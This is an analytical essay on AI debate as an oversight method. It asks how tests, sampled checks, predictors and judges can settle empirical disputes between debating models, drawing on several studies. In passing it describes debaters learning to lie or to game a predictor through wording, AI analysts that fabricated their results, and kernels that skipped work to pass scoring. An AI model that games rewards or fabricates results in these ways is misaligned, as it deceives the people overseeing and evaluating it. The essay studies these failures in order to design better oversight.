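The rule must also cover results that fit neither side. Melloni and colleagues sorted possible failures into those that would count firmly against a theory and those that might come from the methods. A judge could treat the second kind as undecided. But if an undecided test gives each debater half a point, the one with the weaker case will want a vague test. Suppose Bob knows his claim is false. A clear test with a 5% false-pass rate gives him 0.05 points on average. A vague test that comes out undecided 80% of the time, with the same false-pass rate otherwise, gives him 0.41.

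One alternative is to say in advance who loses if the result is unclear. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who later became a leading supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch had to produce the evidence, so an unclear result meant Chalmers won. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that Cogitate's results supported the concession. Such a bet always produces a winner, but as a training rule it would punish true claims that have little evidence, as POPPER's rule would. A fairer option is to let the human judge decide unclear cases based on the arguments, as if there had been no test. Bob then gains from a vague test only if he expects to persuade the judge.

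### Agreement as a condition of entry

At the start of a debate, both sides could agree on general terms, such as who runs the test, the acceptable rate of false passes and what happens if the result is unclear. They would write the specific rule once they reached the leaf claim, but before anyone ran the test or looked at the data. A developer could instead require them to agree on the rule before the debate starts, but in most debates this would be too early, because the leaf claim emerges only as the debaters argue.

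The harder problem is a debater that refuses to agree to a test. Bob can block every test he expects to lose if refusing carries no penalty. But if refusing means losing the debate, Alice can propose an absurd test and win when he turns it down. Some labour disputes are settled by *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one proposal and a neutral arbitrator must pick one of the two unchanged. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate. Alice and Bob could each submit a decision rule, and the judge would choose the fairer one. The judge would need to understand the test well enough to recognise a slanted rule, but wouldn't need to know whether the leaf claim is true.

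## Running only a few of the experiments

Even when debaters agree on a test, somebody has to run it, and one round in the A-Lab's furnaces takes about seven hours. Training may involve many thousands of debates, so a developer can't run a laboratory experiment for each. The developer can instead use protocols that need very few measurements, test a random sample of claims, or train a model to predict the results.

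### One experiment to choose between two models

Suppose two AI models predict how proteins interact, and Alice and Bob disagree about which is more accurate. Testing one prediction often means making and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope. *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, uses this as its motivating example and shows how two rivals can settle such a dispute with a single experiment.

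The verifier draws a random sample of proteins and sends the list to Alice and Bob. For each protein, they both report what the two models predict and what really happens. If their reports match, the verifier counts each model's errors. If they differ, it checks one disputed entry and uses the whole report of whichever side was right. An honest side's entries are all true, so a side with one false entry must be the liar.

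The table shows roughly how many experiments it takes to compare the models to within one percentage point, ignoring constants.

| Help available | Experiments the verifier runs | Results the helpers must know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | none |
| One untrusted adviser | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two rivals, one of them honest | 1 | 10,000 |

With a single adviser, the verifier has to run about 100 experiments in secret and compare the adviser's answers with the results. A rival adviser makes this unnecessary by pointing out the false answers. But both advisers still need to know roughly 10,000 results, which is reasonable if they have a large archive of past experiments, but not if the question is new.

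The protocol can also separate two models that are almost equally good. If they differ on only one protein in a million, a random sample will probably include none of those proteins, so the verifier has the rivals find the differences. The verifier catches lies about how many there are by repeatedly halving the list, much as it would trace an error in a long computation. It still needs only one experiment, but the rivals may have to go through every possible input, about a trillion if each input is 40 bits long. Canetti and his co-authors show that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, there is no general shortcut.

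They also assume that the verifier knows how often each protein matters in practice and can choose which experiment to run. A verifier that receives results only for randomly chosen proteins would need about 100 results for the same precision, even with two rivals.

If the verdict relies on one experiment, and that experiment gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the liar wins 5% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent runs would reduce this to under 1%. An honest mistake by one of the rivals is harder to fix. If Alice is guessing some of the results, a few of the disputed entries will be her own errors, and if the verifier tests one of those, it will adopt Bob's entire report, including his lies.

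### Proofs about distributions

Other disputes are about how varied a set of outcomes is. Suppose a simulation can end in any of *N* = 1,000,000 states, and Alice claims that only a third of them ever occur. Without her help, the verifier needs on the order of *N*/log *N* runs to estimate this, or about 70,000. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shows that if Alice knows how likely each state is, the verifier can check her claim with on the order of √*N* runs, or about 1,000. Both figures leave out constants, and the second also leaves out logarithmic factors, so the real difference could be much smaller.

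*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017), which began this line of research, describes a simple way to get such a reduction in runs. Alice writes down the probability of every state. The verifier can work out whether her claim would be true if the list were accurate, so it only has to test whether its own runs fit the list, which takes about √*N* runs. Herman and Rothblum's protocol also shortens Alice's message from a million entries to roughly a thousand.

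Some claims need about √*N* runs whatever Alice does. Suppose she says all million states are equally likely. After 100 runs, the verifier will almost certainly have seen 100 different states, but the same would be true if only half a million states ever occurred. Only repeats can distinguish the two cases, and they are rare until the verifier has made about a thousand runs. Alice can't help, because the verifier already knows what a perfectly even distribution looks like.

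Proving that two distributions differ can be much easier. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, describe a protocol that works like a blind tasting. Suppose Alice claims that a retrained coding agent behaves differently from the old version. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two agents, shows Alice a sample of its work, and asks which agent produced it. If *d* is the distance between the agents' behaviour, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the best possible guesser is right with probability

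$$\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

If the agents are identical, Alice is right half the time. If *d* is 0.5, she can be right 75% of the time. Suppose the verifier plays 30 rounds and upholds her claim if she gets at least 20 right. It will uphold a false claim 5% of the time and a true claim with *d* = 0.5 about 89% of the time. Thirty rounds are enough no matter how many different outputs the agents can produce.

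The verifier has to keep its coin flips secret. Chiesa and Gur prove that a verifier that reveals them can save far fewer samples, and in this game Alice would read the answer from the flips.

In a debate, the same game could support Bob's claim that nothing has changed. Alice wins if she can tell the agents apart, so if she fails, they probably don't differ much. A lone adviser arguing that the agents are the same could fail on purpose, but Alice has no reason to. This works only if she can notice a difference when there is one.

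These protocols assume that the adviser knows the whole distribution. In later work, Herman and Rothblum consider an adviser who also has to learn about it from samples. That is closer to real research, but someone still has to collect the adviser's samples.

### How much a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a different saving, which is how little of a debate the judge has to read. They call the minimum number of bits the *debate query complexity*. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. As in the one-round alternative to halving, Alice writes out every step and Bob names a faulty gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, then reads the gate's output and its two inputs and checks that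 step. For a circuit with *s* gates, this comes to

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or 23 here. A judge can't do much better if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. With 19 yes-or-no readings, each chosen in light of the earlier ones, there are only about half a million places that the judge could ever look, so some of the input could never affect the verdict. Choosing where to look at random saves at most a few bits.

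This figure measures how much the judge reads, not how many experiments are run. The bits are already in the input or the transcript, and both debaters have seen the whole input. If the input is a table of a million experimental results, someone had to run a million experiments to fill it in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open how many questions the judge would need to ask a human when the debate depends on human values.

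### When a few answers made the judge worse

In the protocols above, the rules or an opponent determine what the verifier checks. In an April 2026 experiment, the judge chose what to check, and running a few checks made its verdicts worse.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to invent three continents, each with about a page of politics and history, and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the page and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw the debate but not the page. It could ask an oracle, also a copy of the larger model, whether the page supported an assertion. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

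| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, larger judge | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except those in the last row, which are based on only 39. The larger judge was wrong nearly five times as often with two questions as with none.

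The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had judged correctly without the oracle but incorrectly with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked the oracle about a true or roughly true statement by the honest side, and the oracle had said no. For example, the page said that one government had paid a penalty in iron, but didn't mention whether the government had disputed it. The judge asked whether the page said the government had paid "without dispute". The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and this counted against the honest side.

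The smaller judge mostly made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, then took the oracle's confirmation as support for that side's answer. An irrelevant claim is just as likely to be true whichever side is right, so the confirmation should not have changed the judge's view.

A better oracle might prevent many of the larger judge's errors, so the experiment doesn't show that limited checking is harmful in general. The result with 20 questions is encouraging, but a judge with a 1.9% error rate would also get all 39 debates right almost half the time.

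Laboratory results could mislead a judge in the same ways. A true claim might fail a test because of one careless word, or a test might confirm something that doesn't matter. It would probably help if each debater had to name the statement its case depends on and both could respond to the result. In this experiment, the judge chose its questions without the debaters' help, and the debaters couldn't reply to the oracle's answers.

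### Testing one claim in twenty

The verifier could also test a random sample of claims and penalise the debaters whose claims fail. Debaters whose claims pass lose nothing, whereas a debater who demands a test gives up a stake. Debaters must not know in advance which claims the verifier will test.

Suppose a successful lie is worth *G* to a debater, and the verifier tests 5% of claims. If the test never errs, a liar gains *G* 95% of the time and pays the penalty *P* 5% of the time. Lying is unprofitable only if *P* is greater than 19*G*. If the test misses one lie in five, the verifier catches only 4% of lies, and the penalty must exceed 24*G*. In general, if the verifier tests a share *c* of claims and the test catches a share *s* of the lies it is used on, the penalty must satisfy

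$$P > \frac{1-cs}{cs}\,G.$$

Honest debaters are also penalized, because true claims sometimes fail the test. With a penalty of 24*G* and a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction, an honest debater is penalized on 0.25% of its claims and loses an average of 0.06*G* per claim. If the test has the usual 80% power, the average loss is 0.24*G* per claim. Debaters might then learn to avoid true claims that are hard to confirm.

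Testing fewer claims doesn't reduce this loss, because the penalty needed to deter lying grows as tests become rarer. If 1% of claims are tested and the test misses one lie in five, the penalty must exceed 124*G*. If the test also fails 5% of true claims, an honest debater again loses an average of about 0.06*G* per claim.

Rare tests make training much noisier. Suppose the verifier tests 5% of claims, catches 80% of the lies it tests, and sets the penalty at 30*G*. A lie then loses 0.24*G* on average, but 96% of lies go uncaught and earn *G*. A debater has a 44% chance of telling 20 lies without being caught, in which case training rewards every one of them. It would take about 2,600 lies, of which the verifier tests 130, to distinguish the average loss clearly from chance. If the verifier tested every lie and set the penalty to give the same average loss, about 27 lies would be enough.

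Random checks therefore save tests if debaters understand the penalty and adjust to it in advance, as a company might with a fine. If debaters learn only from being caught, infrequent checks can require more tests in total, almost five times as many in this example. Developers sometimes cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, and a cap would also remove the deterrent.

If an experiment takes three weeks and training continues meanwhile, the model that receives the penalty may no longer argue like the one that lied. The developer can weight the old speech by the current model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's, but such weights quickly become extreme. If the current model is 1% less likely than the old one to choose each word of a 500-word speech, the weight is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%, and the penalty has almost no effect. Pausing training until the result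 arrives avoids this problem but delays training by three weeks.

Canonne and colleagues suggest a similar scheme as future work. The verifier would question the prover in every round but have real data in only some of them, without revealing which. To pass, the prover would have to answer every question as if the verifier could check it.

### Predicting the result

Another way to avoid running an experiment is to predict what it would show. In several large replication projects, researchers bet on whether published findings would replicate, and the market prices correctly predicted the outcome about seven times in ten.

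Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety training, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The training data was 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, and the model could search older papers for related results. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time, up from about half before training. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while groups of five experts who voted on each pair were right 48.9% of the time.

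They also tested the model on 33 unpublished ideas whose results it couldn't have seen. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 cases (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model can predict the results of new experiments.

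Later work suggests that predictors can be small but need good data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task match or beat the strongest general-purpose ones, though it doesn't establish how much they help researchers choose ideas. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 AI experiments that had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, an average of 65 hours each. They asked a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, to predict how much each proposed change would improve a system.

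When the model saw only descriptions, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real ones. When it also saw results from earlier experiments on the same system, the average correlation rose to 0.77. If predictions and results are normally distributed, it would put about 79% of pairs in the right order, up from 68%. On one system, the weakest of 13 language models did better with past results than the strongest did without them.

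Results from other systems helped less, and could lead to wrong predictions from a simpler method that looked up similar experiments. Some changes to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) had helped elsewhere, so this method predicted that a similar change would improve a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used a good optimizer of that type, and the change made it worse. The language model correctly predicted this from the description alone.

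A verifier could also use predictions to choose which experiments to run. When Wang and colleagues' model picked three of 16 experiments, giving it past results from the same system reduced the gap between its best pick and the best available experiment by 58% on average. A debate would need a different selection rule, because the most useful experiment is usually one whose result is uncertain and would change the verdict, rather than the one most likely to succeed.

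### Debaters who learn to persuade the predictor

If predictions decide who wins, debaters will learn to make claims the predictor rates highly. This is the same problem as optimising against a flawed simulator, except that debaters can also exploit wording. Wen and colleagues' model was right about 81% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised one, but only 62% when it wasn't. Alice could exploit this by describing her idea in more specialised terms. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas had little effect, but none of these tests used a debater that had practised against the predictor thousands of times.

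Wen and colleagues concede that their model may rely on superficial features, but suggest using it to reward systems that generate ideas. Wang and colleagues cite WMRL, a system that already trains research agents on predicted results.

The usual reply is that some randomly chosen real experiments can keep the predictor honest. One way to use them is to correct the reward directly. Let *p* be the predicted probability that Alice's claim passes, and let *r* be the real result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the verifier tests 5% of claims, it can pay her *p* for an untested claim and *p* + 20(*r* − *p*) for a tested one. Her average reward is then

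$$p + 0.05 \times 20\,(r-p) = r.$$

On average, she gets exactly what the real experiment would have given her, even if she has fooled the predictor. Suppose her claim is false and the predictor gives it a 90% chance of passing. She earns 0.9 if nobody tests it and loses 17.1, which is 19 times as much, if somebody does. If the predictor gives the claim only a 10% chance, she earns 0.1 or loses 1.9. A good predictor makes training less noisy because it leaves smaller errors for the real experiments to correct.

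Real results can also show when the predictor needs retraining. A well-calibrated predictor is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. If the verifier tests 100 random claims a week and debaters learn a trick that lowers the predictor's accuracy from 77% to 60%, the drop will probably be obvious within a week. But if the trick works on only one claim in 50, the 100 tests will include about two examples, too few to notice. Neither Wen's nor Wang's team trained debaters against its predictor, so it is unclear how quickly such tricks would appear.

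Bob could help catch the rare tricks by pointing them out and asking for a real test. The verifier should keep those tests separate from the random ones when it measures calibration, because the claims Bob attacks are probably false more often than average.

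## Which empirical claims these tests can settle

Reducing experimental work is useful only if an experiment can settle the claim. The table compares the main disputes covered so far. A dispute counts as closed if the two sides eventually agreed, or if a neutral party could reasonably treat the question as decided.

| Claim | Test | Who chose it | Time or cost | Main source of error | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
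| This model came from this training program | Rerunning one disputed operation | The client, in advance | More than twice the computation of one run | Chips that round differently | Yes, if one server is honest |
| This program is correct | Hidden tests | Contest or benchmark makers | Seconds | Missing or overly strict tests | By a valid failing input, not by a pass |
| Robot policy A beats policy B | Simulation | The simulator's developers | About a seventh of the time of real trials, once someone has built the scene | Contact between objects | Usually for large gaps, often not for small ones |
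| This kernel is correct and much faster | Automatic scoring code | The company making the claim | A minute or more per kernel | A flaw that let kernels skip the work | Yes, after outsiders reran them |
| This gene regulates interleukin-2 | Up to five analyses of existing data | POPPER's own agents | About a tenth of the experts' time | Tests that don't bear on the claim | Not reliably, and never by a fail |
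| Immigration reduces support for welfare | Regressions on survey data | Each analyst | 15 minutes and $1.68 | Selecting among analyses | No |
| This antidepressant beats a placebo | Randomised trials | The company, with its plan filed first | Estimates vary enormously | Unpublished failures | Yes for the regulator, less so for doctors |
| A robotic laboratory made 41 new compounds | X-ray patterns read by software | The laboratory's researchers | About seven hours per round of heating | Patterns that fit several compounds | Partly, once "new" meant less |
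| One of two theories of consciousness is right | Brain recordings | Both sides together | Seven years | Assumptions linking theory to prediction | No |
| Happiness stops rising at high incomes | Joint reanalysis | Both sides, with an arbiter | No new data | Questions that couldn't separate happy people from very happy ones | Yes |

### Why some disputes closed

Ten disputes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they weren't chosen at random. But the ones that were settled had several things in common, and each plausibly helped.

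A test can settle a claim only if both sides mean the same measurable thing by it. When two servers return different results for a matrix multiplication, the dispute is about particular numbers. Leeman et al. and Szymanski et al. meant different things by a "new" compound, so no X-ray pattern could have settled that part of their dispute. Some of that disagreement ended when Szymanski's team gave up the stronger claim and kept the weaker one.

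The two sides also need to fix the decision rule before they see the result, because otherwise the loser can propose another analysis. The AI analysts that Miao and colleagues studied had no such rule. On the immigration question, the gap in statistical significance between agents with opposing beliefs was about nine times as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The consciousness study had a rule for each prediction but none for combining them, so each camp could stress the results it liked. The happiness study is only a partial exception, because earlier work had fixed the income at which the plateau should begin.

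These tests can detect an effect, even a small one, only if it is large compared with the noise. The happiness study could detect a small effect because it had data from tens of thousands of people. The trial of AI help for beginners in biology had too few successes to rule out a large benefit.

Neither side in a debate should control the test. Sakana's evaluation of its own kernels looked convincing until outsiders ran them. Drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA sees the plans first, so they can't hide failures from the agency.

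The answer must also be worth more than the test. Suppose a wrong verdict costs *V*, and a test raises the judge's chance of being right from *a* to *b*. The test is worth running if

$$(b-a)\,V > \text{cost of the test}.$$

The A-Lab's 13 attempts at one compound used roughly $10,000 worth of equipment, at about $800 a sample. If they raised a judge's accuracy from 80% to 95%, they would be worth running only when a wrong verdict cost more than about $70,000. If the judge were already 90% accurate, a wrong verdict would have to cost more than about $200,000 to justify reaching 95%.

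Better tests can settle more claims. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, build a simulated scene from a video of a real one. This takes 5 to 10 minutes of recording, about half an hour of computing and a few minutes of arranging objects. In their trials, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.9, although a simulation with a correlation that high can still rank the wrong system first. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports cutting the estimated false-positive rate of its software tests from 62% to 4% by altering existing inputs to create extra tests and dropping problems with too few tests.

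A dispute can meet all these conditions and still end with the wrong answer. If the judge and both debaters trust a faulty simulator that throws cans out of baskets, they can agree on a rule, run the test with few resources and get a clear but incorrect result.

### A box that makes electricity for ever

Universal laws are hard to test, no matter how easy experiments become to run. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and a commenter called bhauth discussed an example in an online exchange about AI debate.

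Bhauth imagined an inventor showing a boss a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An honest adviser objects that perpetual-motion machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know the physics. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and the boss is convinced. If the adviser proposes checking other machines, the inventor can point to the sun, which nobody has ever seen burn out.

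Shah replied that the adviser could at least argue that a little electricity isn't evidence of an endless supply. The debaters could also break the dispute down until they disagreed about the outcome of an experiment the boss could perform. The boss would then pick the right winner without understanding why perpetual motion is impossible, which Shah sees as a main purpose of debate.

It's easy to design an experiment for one particular box. Suppose the box is sealed, weighs 10 kilograms and powers a 100-watt lamp. If it were all petrol and turned all of that energy into electricity, the lamp would go out within about 53 days. If the lamp goes out, the inventor is wrong. If it is still on after two months, the boss has learned only that the box doesn't run on petrol. The box might contain a nuclear battery, and no finite run can show that the supply is endless.

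Bhauth replied that people need abstract concepts such as entropy and potential energy to conclude from a practical number of experiments that no such machine can work. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately.

Shah agreed but didn't think it mattered. The adviser could argue that energy is always conserved, that electricity is a form of energy, and that the box has no infinite source of energy, so it can't produce electricity forever. The inventor has to reject at least one of these steps, and the debate continues on that step alone. If he rejects conservation of energy, the adviser can break it down into claims that people have tested the law many times, that the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. Shah thought the debate would reach something concrete fairly quickly. He thought a longer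 debate would probably work even without appeals to scientific authority, but found it harder to say how it would go.

Bhauth then asked what would happen if the boss said "What is energy?" and nobody could explain it. Shah didn't expect such a large gap between debaters and judge if the debaters had unlimited time to explain, and he wanted developers to keep the gap small. Bhauth thought gaps this large were already common between people.

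So they still disagree about whether a judge can always learn the concepts it needs. Irving and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't have to. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. But Irving and colleagues concede that people routinely reason with concepts they can't formalise, and bhauth's objection is strongest for those concepts.

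Shah seems right that the boss could pick the winner in the box example. But his argument relies on a long record of tests by people who did understand energy. An AI system that had discovered a new law would have no such record, and the judge would have to decide whether a few hundred new experiments covered the case in dispute.

### Other claims that are hard to test

A test can't repeat a single past event. Suppose Bob says that an AI agent never ran the experiment in its report. Rerunning the experiment shows whether the reported numbers are right, but a well-informed agent could have made up numbers that match. Bertran and colleagues saw this kind of problem in pilot runs, where some AI analysts invented all their results and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Their AI auditor could check for this because it had the complete record of each run, whereas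 a later test without that record might have missed it.

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, coined the word *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that people can ask of science but science can't answer. Some are about outcomes decades away. Engineers could build a prototype of a dam meant to last 100 years, but it would make little sense to wait for weaknesses to appear before building the next one. A debater might propose a faster test, such as soaking the steel in a tank of hot salt water. The debaters would then have to argue whether a month in the tank equals ten years in a river.

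Other tests are too dangerous to run, such as disabling all the safety systems of a working nuclear reactor. Engineers instead estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the failure rates of individual components, and might arrive at one accident per 10 million years of reactor operation. Weinberg distrusted such estimates because nobody can prove that the list of possible failures is complete. Waiting for accidents wouldn't help much either, because at that rate 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would still have a 37% chance of no accident. Simulation can replace some dangerous tests of robots, but in *MANIGUARD* the simulations reproduced unsafe behaviour without predicting how often it would happen.

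Weinberg's example of a very small effect is the genetic damage from low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems for some groups of people. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems raises the mutation rate by half a percent. Weinberg estimated that detecting this increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at the 60% level.

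A simple calculation supports his figures. Suppose a fraction *p* of unexposed mice have a new mutation of the kind researchers are counting, and radiation raises that fraction by a proportion δ. To compare exposed and unexposed mice, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2z^2}{p\,\delta^2}$$

animals, where *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 95% level and 0.253 at the 60% level. With δ = 0.005 and 5.3 mutations per 100,000 mice, the totals for both groups are 8.2 billion and 194 million. Weinberg doesn't state a mutation rate, so this one is an assumption, but the ratio between the two totals doesn't depend on it. A test of this size would still miss a true effect half the time. For 80% power, it would need about 19 billion mice.

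William Russell used over 2 million mice in his radiation studies, a number the Cato Institute expects nobody to approach again. Testing a dose about 30 times as high would reduce the number of mice needed to about 10 million, but scientists would then disagree about whether the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, a question still in dispute more than 40 years later. *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* (Mossman, 2014) explains that US regulators kept the proportional model because they considered other theories no more plausible. *Epidemiology Without Biology* (Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel, 2016) argues that the model has no empirical foundation.

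Engineers made the question matter less in practice by building reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the permitted dose. A developer could sometimes do something similar by choosing a plan that is safe whichever debater is right.

Claims about unobserved causes are also hard to test because, as Huang and colleagues point out, researchers can't directly test a statement such as "a gene causes a disease". They have to test something it implies, such as that the gene is unusually active in the cells involved in the disease. But the disease could be making the gene active. Switching the gene off in mice is a better test, but it assumes that people respond as mice do. The Duhem–Quine problem therefore applies here as it does to theories of consciousness.

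When no test is practical, the debaters can still argue. Weinberg thought that hearings with opposing sides suited trans-scientific questions better than scientific ones, partly because they make experts say where the science ends. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. They also warn that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won.

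### The judgment that remains

Even in the easiest cases, a person has to decide whether the test is relevant to the claim, whether to trust the instruments, and how much weight to give the result. If a program fails on one input, for example, someone has to decide whether it was supposed to handle that input, whether the computer ran the program correctly, and whether the failure is serious enough to reject the program.

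The best argument that this leaves little for people to do is that they can often reuse these decisions. If 10,000 debates use the same 20 kinds of test, experts can spend a week on each kind instead of a few minutes on each debate. They can also try the tests on claims they already know to be true or false. A test's relevance may be easier to judge than the claim itself, because Bob only has to name one way that Alice's test could succeed if her claim were false. Some evidence suggests that people can agree about relevance. Three of POPPER's authors independently rated how strongly 90 proposed tests bore on the hypotheses being tested, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they had calibrated their ratings first and were using a rubric from their own project.

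The strongest objection is that judging relevance often requires knowledge the judge lacks. The judge would need to know some immunology, for instance, to see what was wrong with POPPER's immune-tissue test. Bob can explain the flaw, but Alice can dispute his explanation, and the judge must again decide between two experts. Reusing a decision also means reusing any mistake in it. Such mistakes matter a lot, since POPPER passed several times as many false claims about genes without a relevance checker.

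Specialists don't always agree about whether a test is sound, either. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields look for major errors in each of 40 analyses. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (This isn't directly comparable with the 0.91 for relevance.)

Debaters would also have a reason to focus on whatever the test doesn't check. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time when it is relevant, but the judge accepts an irrelevant test in 10% of debates. If irrelevant tests favour either side at random, the verdict is right 90.5% of the time. If dishonest debaters learn to make irrelevant tests always favour them, accuracy falls to 85.5%. Making the relevant tests right every time would then raise it only to 90%.

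The optimistic argument seems right for disputes about what a program outputs, where the claim and the test are almost the same thing. It is much weaker for disputes about genes or theories of consciousness, because the judge needs to understand a lot of the science to tell whether a test is relevant.
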